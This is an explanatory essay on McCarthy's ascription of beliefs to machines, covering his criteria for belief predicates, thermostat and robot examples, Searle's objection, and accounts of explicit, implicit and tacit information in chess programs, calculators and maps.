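*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* begins with two standards for ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate but barely useful. McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but admitted that we can understand thermostats well without saying so. He expected ascriptions to be most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

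McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a machine can have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs, and without anything like love or humour. He refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

McCarthy gave practical reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program, even when an engineer has its full text and the text and inputs determine everything it does. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about how the program behaves. If a shared computer won't run someone's job, perhaps the operating system believes that the user doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. A person who knows very little about the system's internal workings can test each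 of these hypotheses.

McCarthy took another example from his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, since it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it.

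McCarthy thought we would need such descriptions even if we knew all of physics. He imagined robots living in John Conway's Life, a grid in which the states of a cell and its eight neighbours determine whether the cell is on or off at the next step. These robots could know the exact laws of their world and its complete starting state, and calculate its history. But the calculation would always lag behind events. If a robot could work out its own next action in time, someone could program it to do the opposite, and the prediction would be false. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would therefore have to ascribe beliefs and goals to its neighbours, and predict that they would do what they believed would achieve their goals. He admitted he had no idea how to prove this.

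### From B(s,p) to β(W,M,B)

McCarthy wrote his rule from states to sentences as a predicate B(s,p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. We can spell it out for any machine whose workings we know. For the delivery robot, two clauses of the rule might be:

- B(s, "The battery is low") is true if and only if the battery register in state s holds a number below 11.5.
- B(s, "Door 3 is locked") is true if and only if the database in state s contains Locked(Door3).

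The sentences p belong to the ascription language L, which the describer chooses for convenience. Here L is English. McCarthy thought the best L for AI research might be a restricted part of the researcher's own language that excludes the self-referential sentences that lead to paradox.

He called such a rule a first-order structural definition, "structural" because it refers to the machine's internal state. Many philosophers preferred to define mental qualities by behaviour, but McCarthy objected that one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, politeness might keep him from telling someone that he thinks them thick-headed. He also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand a computer. The behaviourist would get nowhere by defining each quality by its outward effects, but if he made the bold guess that the machine contains a memory, an arithmetic unit and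 a control structure, he could derive predictions and test them.

Our two clauses apply only to this robot. A general definition would be a predicate B(W,M,s,p), true when machine M, in world W and state s, believes p. McCarthy thought it impossible to give a first-order definition of this kind. One obstacle is that the same information-processing system could be made of relays, neurons or logic gates, so a definition in physical terms would have to cover an unlimited variety of mechanisms. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that even someone who knew the physical structure of an artificial man in detail could not define its mental qualities physically. McCarthy thought this argument ruled out a first-order structural definition of mental qualities, but not another kind of definition.

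McCarthy's alternative was a predicate, β(W,M,B), which is true when the belief predicate B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs B assigns to M agree with our ideas of what M would believe. These beliefs may be false, which would be impossible if belief were correlation with the world. Because β takes a predicate as an argument, he called this a second-order definition.

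The definition applies to whole sets of beliefs, but we can recover single beliefs from it. A machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good B makes B(s,p) true:

∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p)).

If no predicate is good for M, this formula is true for every p, so M believes everything. We therefore have to add the condition that at least one good predicate exists, and McCarthy noted that a second-order definition cannot guarantee this. It cannot guarantee that only one exists either, although McCarthy (1986) argued in a letter to Dennett that reasonably elaborate robots would have only one interpretation, much as a long cryptogram has only one solution.

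The formula is a general second-order definition of belief in terms of W, M, s and p, since "for every B" ranges over predicates. The general definition McCarthy thought impossible was a first-order one. He suspected that some second-order definitions have no first-order equivalent, and logic does supply examples. No first-order formula about towns and the roads between them can express that it is possible to drive from any town to any other, because any given formula can describe routes only up to some fixed length. A formula about sets of towns can express it: for every set that contains some towns but not all, a road leads from a town inside the set to a town outside it. McCarthy conjectured that many arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of proofs that these concepts need second-order definitions, but he gave no such proof for belief.

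### What makes a belief predicate good

McCarthy listed seven criteria for β. The examples from the delivery robot are added here.

- The machine's beliefs should include the sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them. If the robot believes that Door 3 is locked and that it can't pass locked doors, it should believe that it can't pass Door 3. It need not believe that 89 is the smallest prime factor of 8,633.
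- Beliefs should change in a reasonable way over time, and not too fast. New ones should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive as messages or observations.
- The set of beliefs should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy knew that in logic a set of sentences is either consistent or not. But he thought that we will sometimes have to ascribe contradictory beliefs to people and machines, and should then look for areas of consistency.
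- If we treat some beliefs as goals, of the form "It would be good if …", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour we can explain in this way, the better. We should also treat changes in its internal state as changes of belief, as far as this is reasonable.
- If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. Ideally, its communications should serve the goals we ascribe.
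- Where necessary, we should ascribe beliefs about the machine's own mind, such as a belief that it doesn't know how to get to Boston.
- We should prefer the more economical predicate. If everything the machine believes under B₁ it also believes under B₂, but not the reverse, and B₁ explains all the same state changes and outputs, then B₁ is better. A predicate that works for a family of machines is also better than one that works for a single machine.

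The first criterion avoids logical omniscience, but only by leaving "obvious" undefined. The last criterion excludes unnecessary beliefs. For example, we could ascribe to the robot a permanent belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, which would be consistent with everything it does, but we don't need that belief to explain its behavior. For the same reason, the best predicate for a stone assigns it no beliefs.

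The exception for lying could be used to defend almost any ascription of belief. If the robot reports that Door 3 is locked, we can still insist that it believes the door is open by adding that it wants to deceive us. But we would then have to explain what it gains from the deception and why it turns back at the door. Each explanation would add more beliefs and goals, which is why the criteria work best together.

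McCarthy did not weight the criteria. He conceded that they were vague, but thought they should remain "rather vague" even after further work, because we want to ascribe beliefs in a whole family of cases. He wrote that the vagueness would do harm if the criteria allowed widely different ascriptions to the same machine, or ascriptions far from our intuitions. He doubted that either would happen with machines of practical interest.

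### Two predicates for one thermostat

McCarthy's main example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. Let r be the reading of its thermometer and d the setting on its dial, so that its state s includes both numbers. The simplest belief predicate, B₁, involves only three sentences:

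- B₁(s, "The room is too cold") is true when r ≤ d − 1.
- B₁(s, "The room is too hot") is true when r ≥ d + 1.
- B₁(s, "The room is OK") is true otherwise.

We also ascribe to the thermostat the goal "The room should be OK". When the dial is set to 20 degrees and the reading is 18, it believes that the room is too cold and signals the furnace. When the reading is 20, it believes that the room is OK and sends no signal, whether the furnace is on or off. Under B₁, it has no belief about the furnace.

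McCarthy also mentioned a slightly more complex predicate, which we can call B₂. Under B₂, the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. In the state just described, it believes "The temperature is 18" and "The temperature should be 20". The table shows how well both predicates meet McCarthy's criteria.

| Criterion | B₁: too cold, too hot or OK | B₂: actual and desired temperature |
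|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Nothing to add | We should add "The room is too cold", which follows from the two temperatures and the one-degree margin |
| Reasonable change | Good when the room warms or cools, worse when someone turns the dial | Good in both cases |
| Consistency | One belief at a time, so no conflict | No conflict |
| Action that serves the goal | Explains every signal, but treats readings of 18 and 17 as the same belief | Explains every signal, and treats each new reading as a new belief |
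| Honest communication | Hardly applies, since the thermostat sends only commands | The same |
| Beliefs about itself | None needed | None needed |
| Economy | Three sentences | A sentence for each possible reading and each possible setting, plus the three we add |

B₁ and B₂ differ most clearly when someone turns the dial. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is turned from 20 down to 17. Under B₁, the thermostat's belief changes from "The room is too cold" to "The room is too hot", although the room has not changed. Under B₂, it still believes that the temperature is 18, and only its belief about what the temperature should be changes. Together, these two beliefs imply that the room is now too hot.

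Once we add the obvious consequences to B₂, the thermostat believes everything under B₂ that it believes under B₁, and more. McCarthy's rule then selects B₁, the more economical predicate, if it explains all the same state changes and outputs. B₁ explains all the signals to the furnace but not the change in the thermometer from 18 to 17, so the choice depends on whether we want to explain that change too. McCarthy wrote that it was not clear which predicate was better.

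The added consequences also matter if we accept both predicates as reasonably good. By the formula for single beliefs, the thermostat then believes only the sentences that it believes under both. Without the added consequences, no sentence meets this condition, so the thermostat has no beliefs. With them, it believes that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, depending on its state.

Suppose that a thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too high. The dial is at 20 and the room is at 18, but the reading is 21, so the thermostat turns the heat off and the room gets colder. A second thermostat has an accurate thermometer but a loose dial, which points to 20 while the mechanism behind it is set to 17. It correctly reads 18 and also turns the heat off. Under B₁, both thermostats falsely believe that the room is too hot. Under B₂, the first has a false belief about the actual temperature,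 while the second is right about the temperature but wrong about what the owner wants. A repairer using B₂ will therefore replace the first thermostat's thermometer and tighten the second's dial. McCarthy likewise wrote that if we wish to allow for errors in the thermometer, we should ascribe beliefs about what the temperature is.

A working thermometer in the wrong place can produce a false belief too. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. Most people could understand the problem without the word "think", but McCarthy thought the manufacturer was probably right to expect it to help some customers.

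If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat can no longer do anything about a cold room, so its beliefs no longer explain any action. McCarthy would still say that it knows the room is too cold, because this helps with the repair. If the thermostat has registered the cold correctly, the fault must be somewhere else. He justified this by saying that we are entitled, in our own language, to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts.

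The internal structure of "The room is too cold" is likewise, in McCarthy's words, "a part of our language, not its". We can reuse the subject and predicate in other sentences, such as "The kitchen is too cold" or "The room is too noisy", but nothing in the thermostat allows such recombination. B₁ pairs the whole sentence with a range of states, and it would sort the thermostat's states the same way if we replaced its three sentences with the letters P, Q and R. The replacement would only make the sentences less useful to us. An English speaker who hears that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, and wants it to be OK, can work out that the heat should come on, but couldn't work this out from the letter P.

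For a program that reasons with stored sentences, McCarthy hoped that his criteria would approve a predicate under which the program believes the sentences built into it. He said he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if an entirely different set of beliefs did as well or better. Later that year, in *Small Intentional Systems*, McCarthy (1979) allowed that the best beliefs to ascribe to such a system might differ from its stored sentences. For example, a programming error could prevent the delivery robot's planner from ever reading Locked(Door3), so that the robot tries the door several times a day and reports each time that it expects to get through. The sentence is in the robot's database, but a predicate that counts it as a belief explains none of this behaviour.

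### How "deliberate action" can be exact

Some mental terms depend on what a machine would have done in other circumstances. McCarthy proposed calling an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To decide whether the delivery robot's left turn towards the lift is deliberate, we need to know what the robot would have done if it had intended something else.

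McCarthy explained his approach with a small numerical theory in which a quantity u depends on three others by the rule u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. At the moment x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, it is true that if x were 2, then u would be 5, because supposing that x is 2 means changing x and leaving y and z alone. Each quantity can vary by itself because the theory's states form a Cartesian product, meaning that every combination of values for x, y and z counts as a state.

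In the world, the three quantities may depend on one another. Someone could object that if x were 2, then y would be 3. The relevant value would then be f(2,3,1), which may not be 5. The objector can accept the rule for u as a law of nature and still reject the conclusion about what would have happened.

We can read the example as a simple theory of the robot. Let x be its intended destination, with 1 for the lift and 2 for the charger. Let y = 1 mean that the corridor is clear, z = 1 that the motors work, u = 3 that the robot turns left, and u = 5 that it turns right. The robot currently turns left, but it would turn right if we changed only its intention. Within the theory, its left turn is therefore a deliberate action in a precise sense.

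A full description of the machine lists every bit of its memory and the position of every wheel. To find out what the robot would have done with a different intention, we have to decide which bits to change. We could replace the top entry of the subgoal stack, reach(Lift), with reach(Charger). But the memory also holds a route to the lift, computed from the old entry, and the robot might follow that route and turn left anyway. We could also change the route and the delivery order that produced the subgoal, but with a different order the robot might never have entered this corridor. The question has no definite answer at this level because no single complete state counts as the present state with a different intention. McCarthy writes that a useful concept like deliberate action "may seem to vanish if examined too closely".

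He described the relation between the two levels in general terms. Let T be the detailed theory, with states s, and T′ the approximate theory, with states s′. A predicate atp(s,T′) says that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s. In our example it would be false while the robot is switched off. A relation corr(s,s′) matches detailed states to approximate ones, and every state in which T′ applies has a match:

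∀s (atp(s,T′) → ∃s′ corr(s,s′)).

Some quantities appear in both theories and must agree. If f₁(s) is the direction the wheels turn according to the full description, then f₁(s) = f₁′(s′) whenever s and s′ correspond. But T′ may also contain functions with no counterpart in T, such as "what the robot would do if only its intention changed". We could invent a counterpart by specifying exactly which bits to alter, but McCarthy expected such definitions to seem arbitrary, since people use the concept only within the approximate theory.

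McCarthy thought ordinary speakers settle questions about what would have happened in much the same way. One ski instructor says a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables. They don't need to imagine a complete world as similar as possible to ours in which the pupil shifted his weight, as the philosopher David Lewis's account of such sentences would require.

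A theory's precise answers are not evidence that the theory is good. For example, we could describe the thermostat as choosing between comfort and thrift, give each a numerical strength, and calculate exactly what it would have done if it had been thriftier. McCarthy therefore separated questions within a theory, on which people with different philosophies may agree, from the question of whether to accept the theory. Whether to accept it depends on how well it fits a large body of other evidence.

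McCarthy's definition of a free action shows how much the choice of theory matters. An action is free if the machine performs it because it believes "I should do X now", and would not have performed it if that belief had been "I shouldn't do X now". To apply this definition, we must be able to change this one belief and keep the others. But a robot that reasons has derived the belief from others, which still imply that it should do X if they stay the same. The theory therefore has to allow a combination of beliefs that conflicts with the first criterion for a good B, which concerns obvious consequences.

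### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He took McCarthy's ascription of beliefs to thermostats as a sign that something had gone wrong with the study of minds in AI. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He argued that these facts are counterexamples to any theory that denies them, so such a theory is false. If thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere", and the theory can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats or livers.

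Searle added that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must be intrinsic to the systems. If it depended on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He asked his readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, with propositional content, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He did not object to saying that a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thought we say such things because our tools serve our purposes, so we describe them metaphorically in mental terms.

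McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not hold that every machine, even a telephone or a light switch, has beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, and when the beliefs satisfy axioms like those he gave in 1979. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can understand this explanation by drawing on what they already know about fooling people.

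This answers the charge that the mind is everywhere. McCarthy's sentence was about "most machines capable of problem solving performance", but Searle turned it into a claim about most of the machines in a room, including the light switch. The economy criterion excludes stones, and McCarthy doubted that we could ascribe beliefs even to cars, which are more complex than thermostats. An observer who ascribes beliefs to anything, such as a hurricane, has to show that the beliefs change in a reasonable way, serve its goals and explain something that a simpler description would leave out.

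The candle example leaves open whether the thermostat's belief is literal. Searle could accept everything the adult tells the child and call it a helpful metaphor, because he and McCarthy disagree about what belief is. In drafts called *Ascriptionism* (1983), McCarthy held that we should regard belief as something we ascribe rather than an intrinsic property. A child who says that the dog thinks the bone is in her left hand has no definition of thinking, but she has a concept that makes sense of much of what dogs do, as a physicist has the concept of entropy. McCarthy concluded that researchers should study clear and common cases of belief and how they relate to goals and intentions, since he thought arguments about exactly where belief stops were mostly pedantry.

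Searle's argument is weaker as a refutation than it looks, because it assumes what McCarthy disputes, and Searle openly said he was asserting this without argument. But McCarthy's advice to leave the boundaries alone fits poorly with his choice of the thermostat, which is about as far from a clear case of belief as a machine can be. McCarthy admitted that he had defended the thermostat example partly to provoke.

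Searle could make a better argument from McCarthy's own standard, which is that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. If we learn that a woman believes her room is too cold, we expect that she might put on a jumper, close the window, complain to the landlord or worry about the pipes. If we learn that a thermostat believes its room is too cold, we expect only a signal to the furnace. From either ascription we learn that the system has registered the cold and will tend to act against it, but we learn far more from the one about the woman. McCarthy could answer that the extra expectations come from her other beliefs and goals, which we ascribe separately. That is plausible for the landlord and the pipes, but less so for her ability to use the belief in an inference she has never made before, which seems to be part of what we mean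 by saying she has it.

McCarthy had another reason for keeping simple cases such as the thermostat. *Small Intentional Systems* points out that a householder may only be able to describe her thermostat in terms of what it thinks and wants. McCarthy wrote that it would be awkward to allow her to do this and then forbid it once she studied the design. In his reply to Searle, he compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count empty sets and single objects, but including 0 and 1 makes arithmetic simpler.

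Mathematicians can justify counting 0 and 1 as numbers by pointing to the laws this makes simpler, such as the rule that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. To justify ascribing beliefs to thermostats in the same way, McCarthy would need a theory of belief whose laws become simpler or more general when thermostats are included. His 1979 paper offers criteria and examples, but he regretted that it contained no serious axiomatic system.

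## Information a machine uses without putting it in sentences

Chess programs are good examples of how much a machine can do with information that it does not hold as sentences, because they play well and their programmers know how they work. A thermostat is too simple to show this.

### An open file and an early queen

An open file is a column of the chessboard with no pawns on it, along which a rook can attack. The chess programs that McCarthy discussed had at most a number for an opponent's open file. Suppose such a program scores each position by the formula

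score = M + 0.3 × (F − G),

where M is its lead in material, counted in pawns, F is the number of open files that its own rooks occupy, and G is the number that its opponent's rooks occupy. The program looks a few moves ahead and heads for the highest score.

If we say that this program believes its opponent has an open file, we are right that it has detected the file, since it had to count G. We can also predict that it will try to close the file but won't give up a whole pawn to do so. But we would be wrong to expect it to use the belief as a premise. Someone might advise it, "When your opponent has an open file, keep a rook on your back rank." A program that stored this advice and the sentence "My opponent has an open file for his rooks" could infer what to do. Our program has only a term in a sum, and once it has added up the score, the open file has the same effect as any other disadvantage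 worth 0.3 of a pawn. McCarthy concluded that the two programs would need different heuristics, or methods for deciding what to consider and in what order.

Daniel Dennett's chess example concerns a policy rather than a fact about the board. He heard the designer of one program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett noted that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked how this was possible. He first set aside programs whose text never mentions the queen but which construct the goal "deploy the queen" while running, for example by following a rule to deploy the highest-rated piece. Such a program represents the goal explicitly, and we would find it by examining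 the running system.

Cummins then described several programs that never construct such a goal:

- One program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. This ought to keep the queen at home. But the programmers designed the scoring for the later stages of the game and rewarded aggression. Few opening moves by the other pieces are aggressive enough, so the program soon reaches the queen.
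- Another program follows poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Strong opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.
- A third contains the instruction "If it is early in the game then deploy the queen", which it executes without representing it.

The designer's remark fits all of these programs, but they would behave differently in new circumstances. Against a beginner, the program with poor tactics might keep its queen at home, while the one with the instruction would still bring it out. To correct the behavior, a programmer might have to reduce the reward for aggression, replace the tactics or delete the instruction, and she could not tell which from the remark.

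Cummins denied that even the program with the instruction believes it should deploy its queen. He thought a belief must be usable as a premise and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand can meet these conditions, but its instruction cannot. A rubber band likewise conforms to the rule "if pulled then stretch" without believing it. The instruction may exist as text on a disk, but the interpreter (the software that runs the chess program) reads that text, not the program itself. McCarthy's criteria are looser and might allow the belief if it is the most economical explanation of the program's openings. It would still be an odd belief, because losing games would never change it.

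Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, preferred to say that the program wants to get its queen out, because one function of its behaviour is to do so. His example was Cummins's program that rewards aggression. But in that program, bringing the queen out early is a side effect of an arrangement meant to prevent it, so by Chandler's own test the program has no such desire.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an internal language, accepted that a rule about the queen need not appear in the program. But he said the program must explicitly represent the board, because its heuristics need something to work on. McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, agreed that whatever tracks a changing situation must be represented. The argument is a reasonable reply to Dennett, but it does not show that the representation consists of sentences.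 A chess program can record the position as an array of 64 numbers, one for each square.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) distinguishes three ways a system can hold information. In the definition Chandler quotes, information is explicit if the system contains a physical object, such as a formula or string, that has an interpretation and is located where the system can use it, along with a mechanism for reading it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. It is tacit if it is part of how the system works, but the system stores neither the information nor anything that implies it.

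Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of implicit information. A system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit information is a pocket calculator that displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, without looking up any rule. It represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results explicitly, but the rules of arithmetic are present only in the design of its circuits. If it found its answers in a stored table, the table's entries would be explicit.

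In the delivery robot, Locked(Door3) is explicit, as all stored sentences are, and ¬CanPass(Door3) is implicit until the robot derives and stores it. The battery reading of 11.2 volts is not a sentence, but it is also explicit because the control program reads the register and treats its contents as a voltage. The same is true of the numbers in the occupancy grid. A machine can therefore hold plenty of explicit information without storing any sentences. The policy of driving to the charger when the battery is low is tacit, since the robot executes it but has no statement of it.

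Information can be implicit even if the system could never extract it, as with the keypad code hidden in a very large number. Dennett used a separate term, "potentially explicit", for information a system can derive.

A machine can also gain or lose tacit information. Dennett imagined a lift that switches between one program for workdays and another for nights and weekends. While the weekend program runs, the lift behaves appropriately without consulting any record of the day. Cummins described a program for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, its position in the program carries the information that the power supply is working, in roughly the sense used in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's correlation theory. If a programmer adds another route to that instruction that skips the power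 check, the information is lost, even though the instruction has not changed.

Philosophers disagree about whether tacit information is a form of representation. Spitzer argues that it is. She uses Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. She holds that a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic, and that engineers gave them this function. Chandler uses function to exclude the planets, which follow Kepler's laws but not for any purpose.

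Spitzer's argument has a weak point, because we can say at least as naturally that the circuits' function is to do arithmetic as that it is to carry information about how to do it. If having the function of doing arithmetic is enough for tacit representation, then Cummins's rubber band tacitly represents how to stretch, since its manufacturer made it to stretch when pulled. Cummins avoids this difficulty by making the weaker claim that a program's instructions put information into the system and help explain what it does. He holds that this information is neither knowledge nor belief.

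### How cheaply a machine can use what it holds

Written information is explicit under Dennett's definition, no matter how long the machine takes to interpret it. Kirsh argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that this definition gives too much importance to the presence of a structure and too little to the work of using it.

We tend to think of explicit information as like words on a page. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the properties that Kirsh found behind this comparison: a word has a visible location, keeps its meaning when we move it, has a definite meaning, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Information can have some of these properties without the others. Someone can see every word of "the fifth root of 3,125" and still have to calculate to get 5. Another of Kirsh's examples is the sentence "Police police police police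 police". It is grammatical and means that police who are policed by other police themselves police police, but few people can see this at a glance.

Kirsh therefore held that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". The less computation a system needs to extract a piece of information from a structure, the more explicitly the structure encodes it for that system. He counted information as fully explicit only if the system could extract it in constant time, that is, in a time that does not grow with the size of the structure.

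Suppose the delivery robot has to record that there are 360 parcels in the depot. It could write the number in binary, in decimal or as a product of prime factors.

| Question | 101101000 | 360 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can 8 robots share the parcels equally? | Yes, because the last three digits are 0 | Divide the last three digits by 8 | Yes, because there are three 2s |
| Can 5 robots share them equally? | Work through all nine digits | Yes, because the last digit is 0 | Yes, because there is a 5 |
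| Are there more than 350? | Compare the digits with 101011110 | Compare the digits with 350 | Multiply the factors first |
| How many will there be when one more arrives? | Change the last digit to 1 | Change the last digit to 1 | Multiply, add 1 and factor the result, which gives 19 × 19 |

By Kirsh's test, decimal notation makes it explicit whether five robots can share the parcels equally, because the program needs only the last digit, however long the number is. Binary notation doesn't make this explicit, because the work grows with the number of digits. Prime factors make questions about sharing easy but counting very hard, since the factors of 360 don't help find those of 361. The machine also matters, because one with a table of the divisors of every number up to 1,000 could look up the answers about sharing in any of these notations.

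"The robot believes that there are 360 parcels" is an equally good ascription whichever notation the robot uses to store the number. But McCarthy required a good belief predicate to include the sufficiently obvious consequences of a machine's beliefs, and what is obvious depends on the notation. A robot that stores the number's factors can tell at once that five robots could share the parcels equally, but it must multiply the factors to tell that there are more than 350. Kirsh's measure therefore helps define "obvious", which McCarthy left undefined.

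The demand for constant time is harder to defend. Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objected that it keeps virtually all sentences of natural language from counting as explicit. Chandler points out that a machine cannot parse and interpret formulas of first-order logic in constant time, so the demand rules them out too. If the robot's rule about locked doors is not explicit, the term does little to distinguish a database from a calculator's circuits. Steiner objected instead that ease of access is a fact about the machine's abilities and cannot distinguish information it is using now from information it could use later.

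We can avoid Hadley's objection by treating explicitness as a matter of degree. *Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes such a scale but keeps a condition on the structure that holds the information. According to tsvibt's *Explicitness* (2023), even a fully written-out formula is only partly explicit for someone who cannot readily combine it with other ideas. On such a scale, Locked(Door3) is highly explicit for the robot, its consequence about passing the door is slightly less so, and the prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits are hardly explicit.

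### Why a reasoner cannot store all its rules as premises

A robot that stored every fact as a sentence would still need tacit information. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a logician, supplied the argument in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). His example came from geometry, but Door 3 will do just as well. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) If Door 3 is locked, the robot cannot pass it.

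(B) Door 3 is locked.

Achilles wants him to accept the conclusion:

(Z) The robot cannot pass Door 3.

The Tortoise says that he accepts A and B but does not yet see that they oblige him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept that too, and writes it down as another premise:

(C) If A and B are true, then Z is true.

The Tortoise accepts C, but he still does not accept Z. He now has three premises, and he wants to know why these three oblige him to accept Z. Achilles has to add:

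(D) If A, B and C are true, then Z is true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well, and the argument starts again with four premises. With each new premise, Achilles claims that the earlier ones are sufficient. But the premise also makes the list longer, and the Tortoise can raise the same doubt about the new list.

We could fill a computer's database with A, B, C, D and a million more sentences of the same pattern, but if the machine has no procedure for producing new sentences from old ones, it will never add Z. If we give it the procedure "when you find P and P → Q, add Q", it can produce Z from A and B alone. The procedure works because the machine carries it out. Steiner notes that even Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended explicit symbols in the mind, accepted for this reason that rule-following must end in hardwired processes.

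The argument shows that some mechanism must act without first reading an instruction to do so, but not that any particular rule has to remain unwritten. Logicians often replace a rule with an axiom. For example, a system can do without the rule that leads from "P and Q" to P if it contains the axiom (P ∧ Q) → P, but it then needs modus ponens to use the axiom. The robot can also store a description of modus ponens and reason about whether it is reliable. An engineer can store the whole inference procedure as text for an interpreter to read, but the interpreter needs a procedure of its own.

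In McCarthy's pure logical AI, sentences represent all of a program's knowledge and belief. But a robot built this way still needs some way, not itself written in sentences, to match formulas, substitute names for variables and choose which sentences to try first. If Cummins is right that executing a rule is not knowing it, the robot can still be pure, because these abilities are not knowledge. Spitzer counts such know-how as knowledge that the system tacitly represents, so on her view no robot could be pure.

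Engineers often put far more into procedures than Carroll's argument requires. Cummins compares an expert and a novice trying to repair an appliance that won't start. The expert follows the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in." The novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that she should check the plug. The expert is faster, and the two tend to make different kinds of mistakes. But the novice can use her belief in other ways, such as inferring that unplugging a dangerous machine will prevent it from starting, which does not follow from the expert's rule.

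Kirsh reports that Nils Nilsson, who favoured declarative sentences, also expected designers to compile some reactions and useful inferences into procedures. Nilsson thought the need to store and index these procedures would limit how much they could compile. Rosenschein and his colleagues expected to compile much more.

### What a map can express

An occupancy grid is explicit, since the robot stores and reads its numbers, but it represents the world differently from a list of sentences. Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that thinking in maps is possible, although maps cannot express everything that sentences can.

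Maps have advantages for a machine that has to move around. When someone pushes a trolley across the corridor, the robot changes the values of a few squares, and this updates the trolley's distance and direction from everything else on the map. A robot that stored each of these relations as a sentence would have to find and replace all the sentences about the trolley. It might also store sentences saying that the lift is north of the stairs, the stairs are north of the charger and the charger is north of the lift, an arrangement that no ordinary floor plan can show.

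A grid is much less suitable for "The parcel is in room 3 or room 4." The robot's present grid records only whether something stands in each square, so the parcel would need another grid, which for simplicity can have one number per room. Suppose the robot enters 0.5 for rooms 3 and 4 and treats the numbers as independent, as programs for occupancy grids usually do. The numbers then imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, that the parcel is in neither room, which the sentence rules out. If the robot searches room 3 and finds nothing, it changes that room's number to 0 but leaves the number for room 4 at 0.5. A robot that reasoned with the sentence would conclude that the parcel was in room 4.

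An engineer can fix this by making the program keep the sum of the parcel's numbers at 1. When the robot finds room 3 empty, the number for room 4 then rises from 0.5 to 1. The starting numbers are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the procedure that updates them now tacitly contains the information that the parcel is in exactly one room. This method does not work for every sentence containing "or". To represent "The parcel is in room 3 or the lift is broken", the robot would need a table of probabilities for the parcel's location and the state of the lift together.

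"No room is empty" raises a different problem. In logic, we can write it as

∀r (Room(r) → ∃x In(x,r)),

where ∃x means "there is some x". A grid can show a building in which no room is empty, perhaps with a desk in each one. But it then shows the desks in particular places, and the sentence does not imply anything about where things are.

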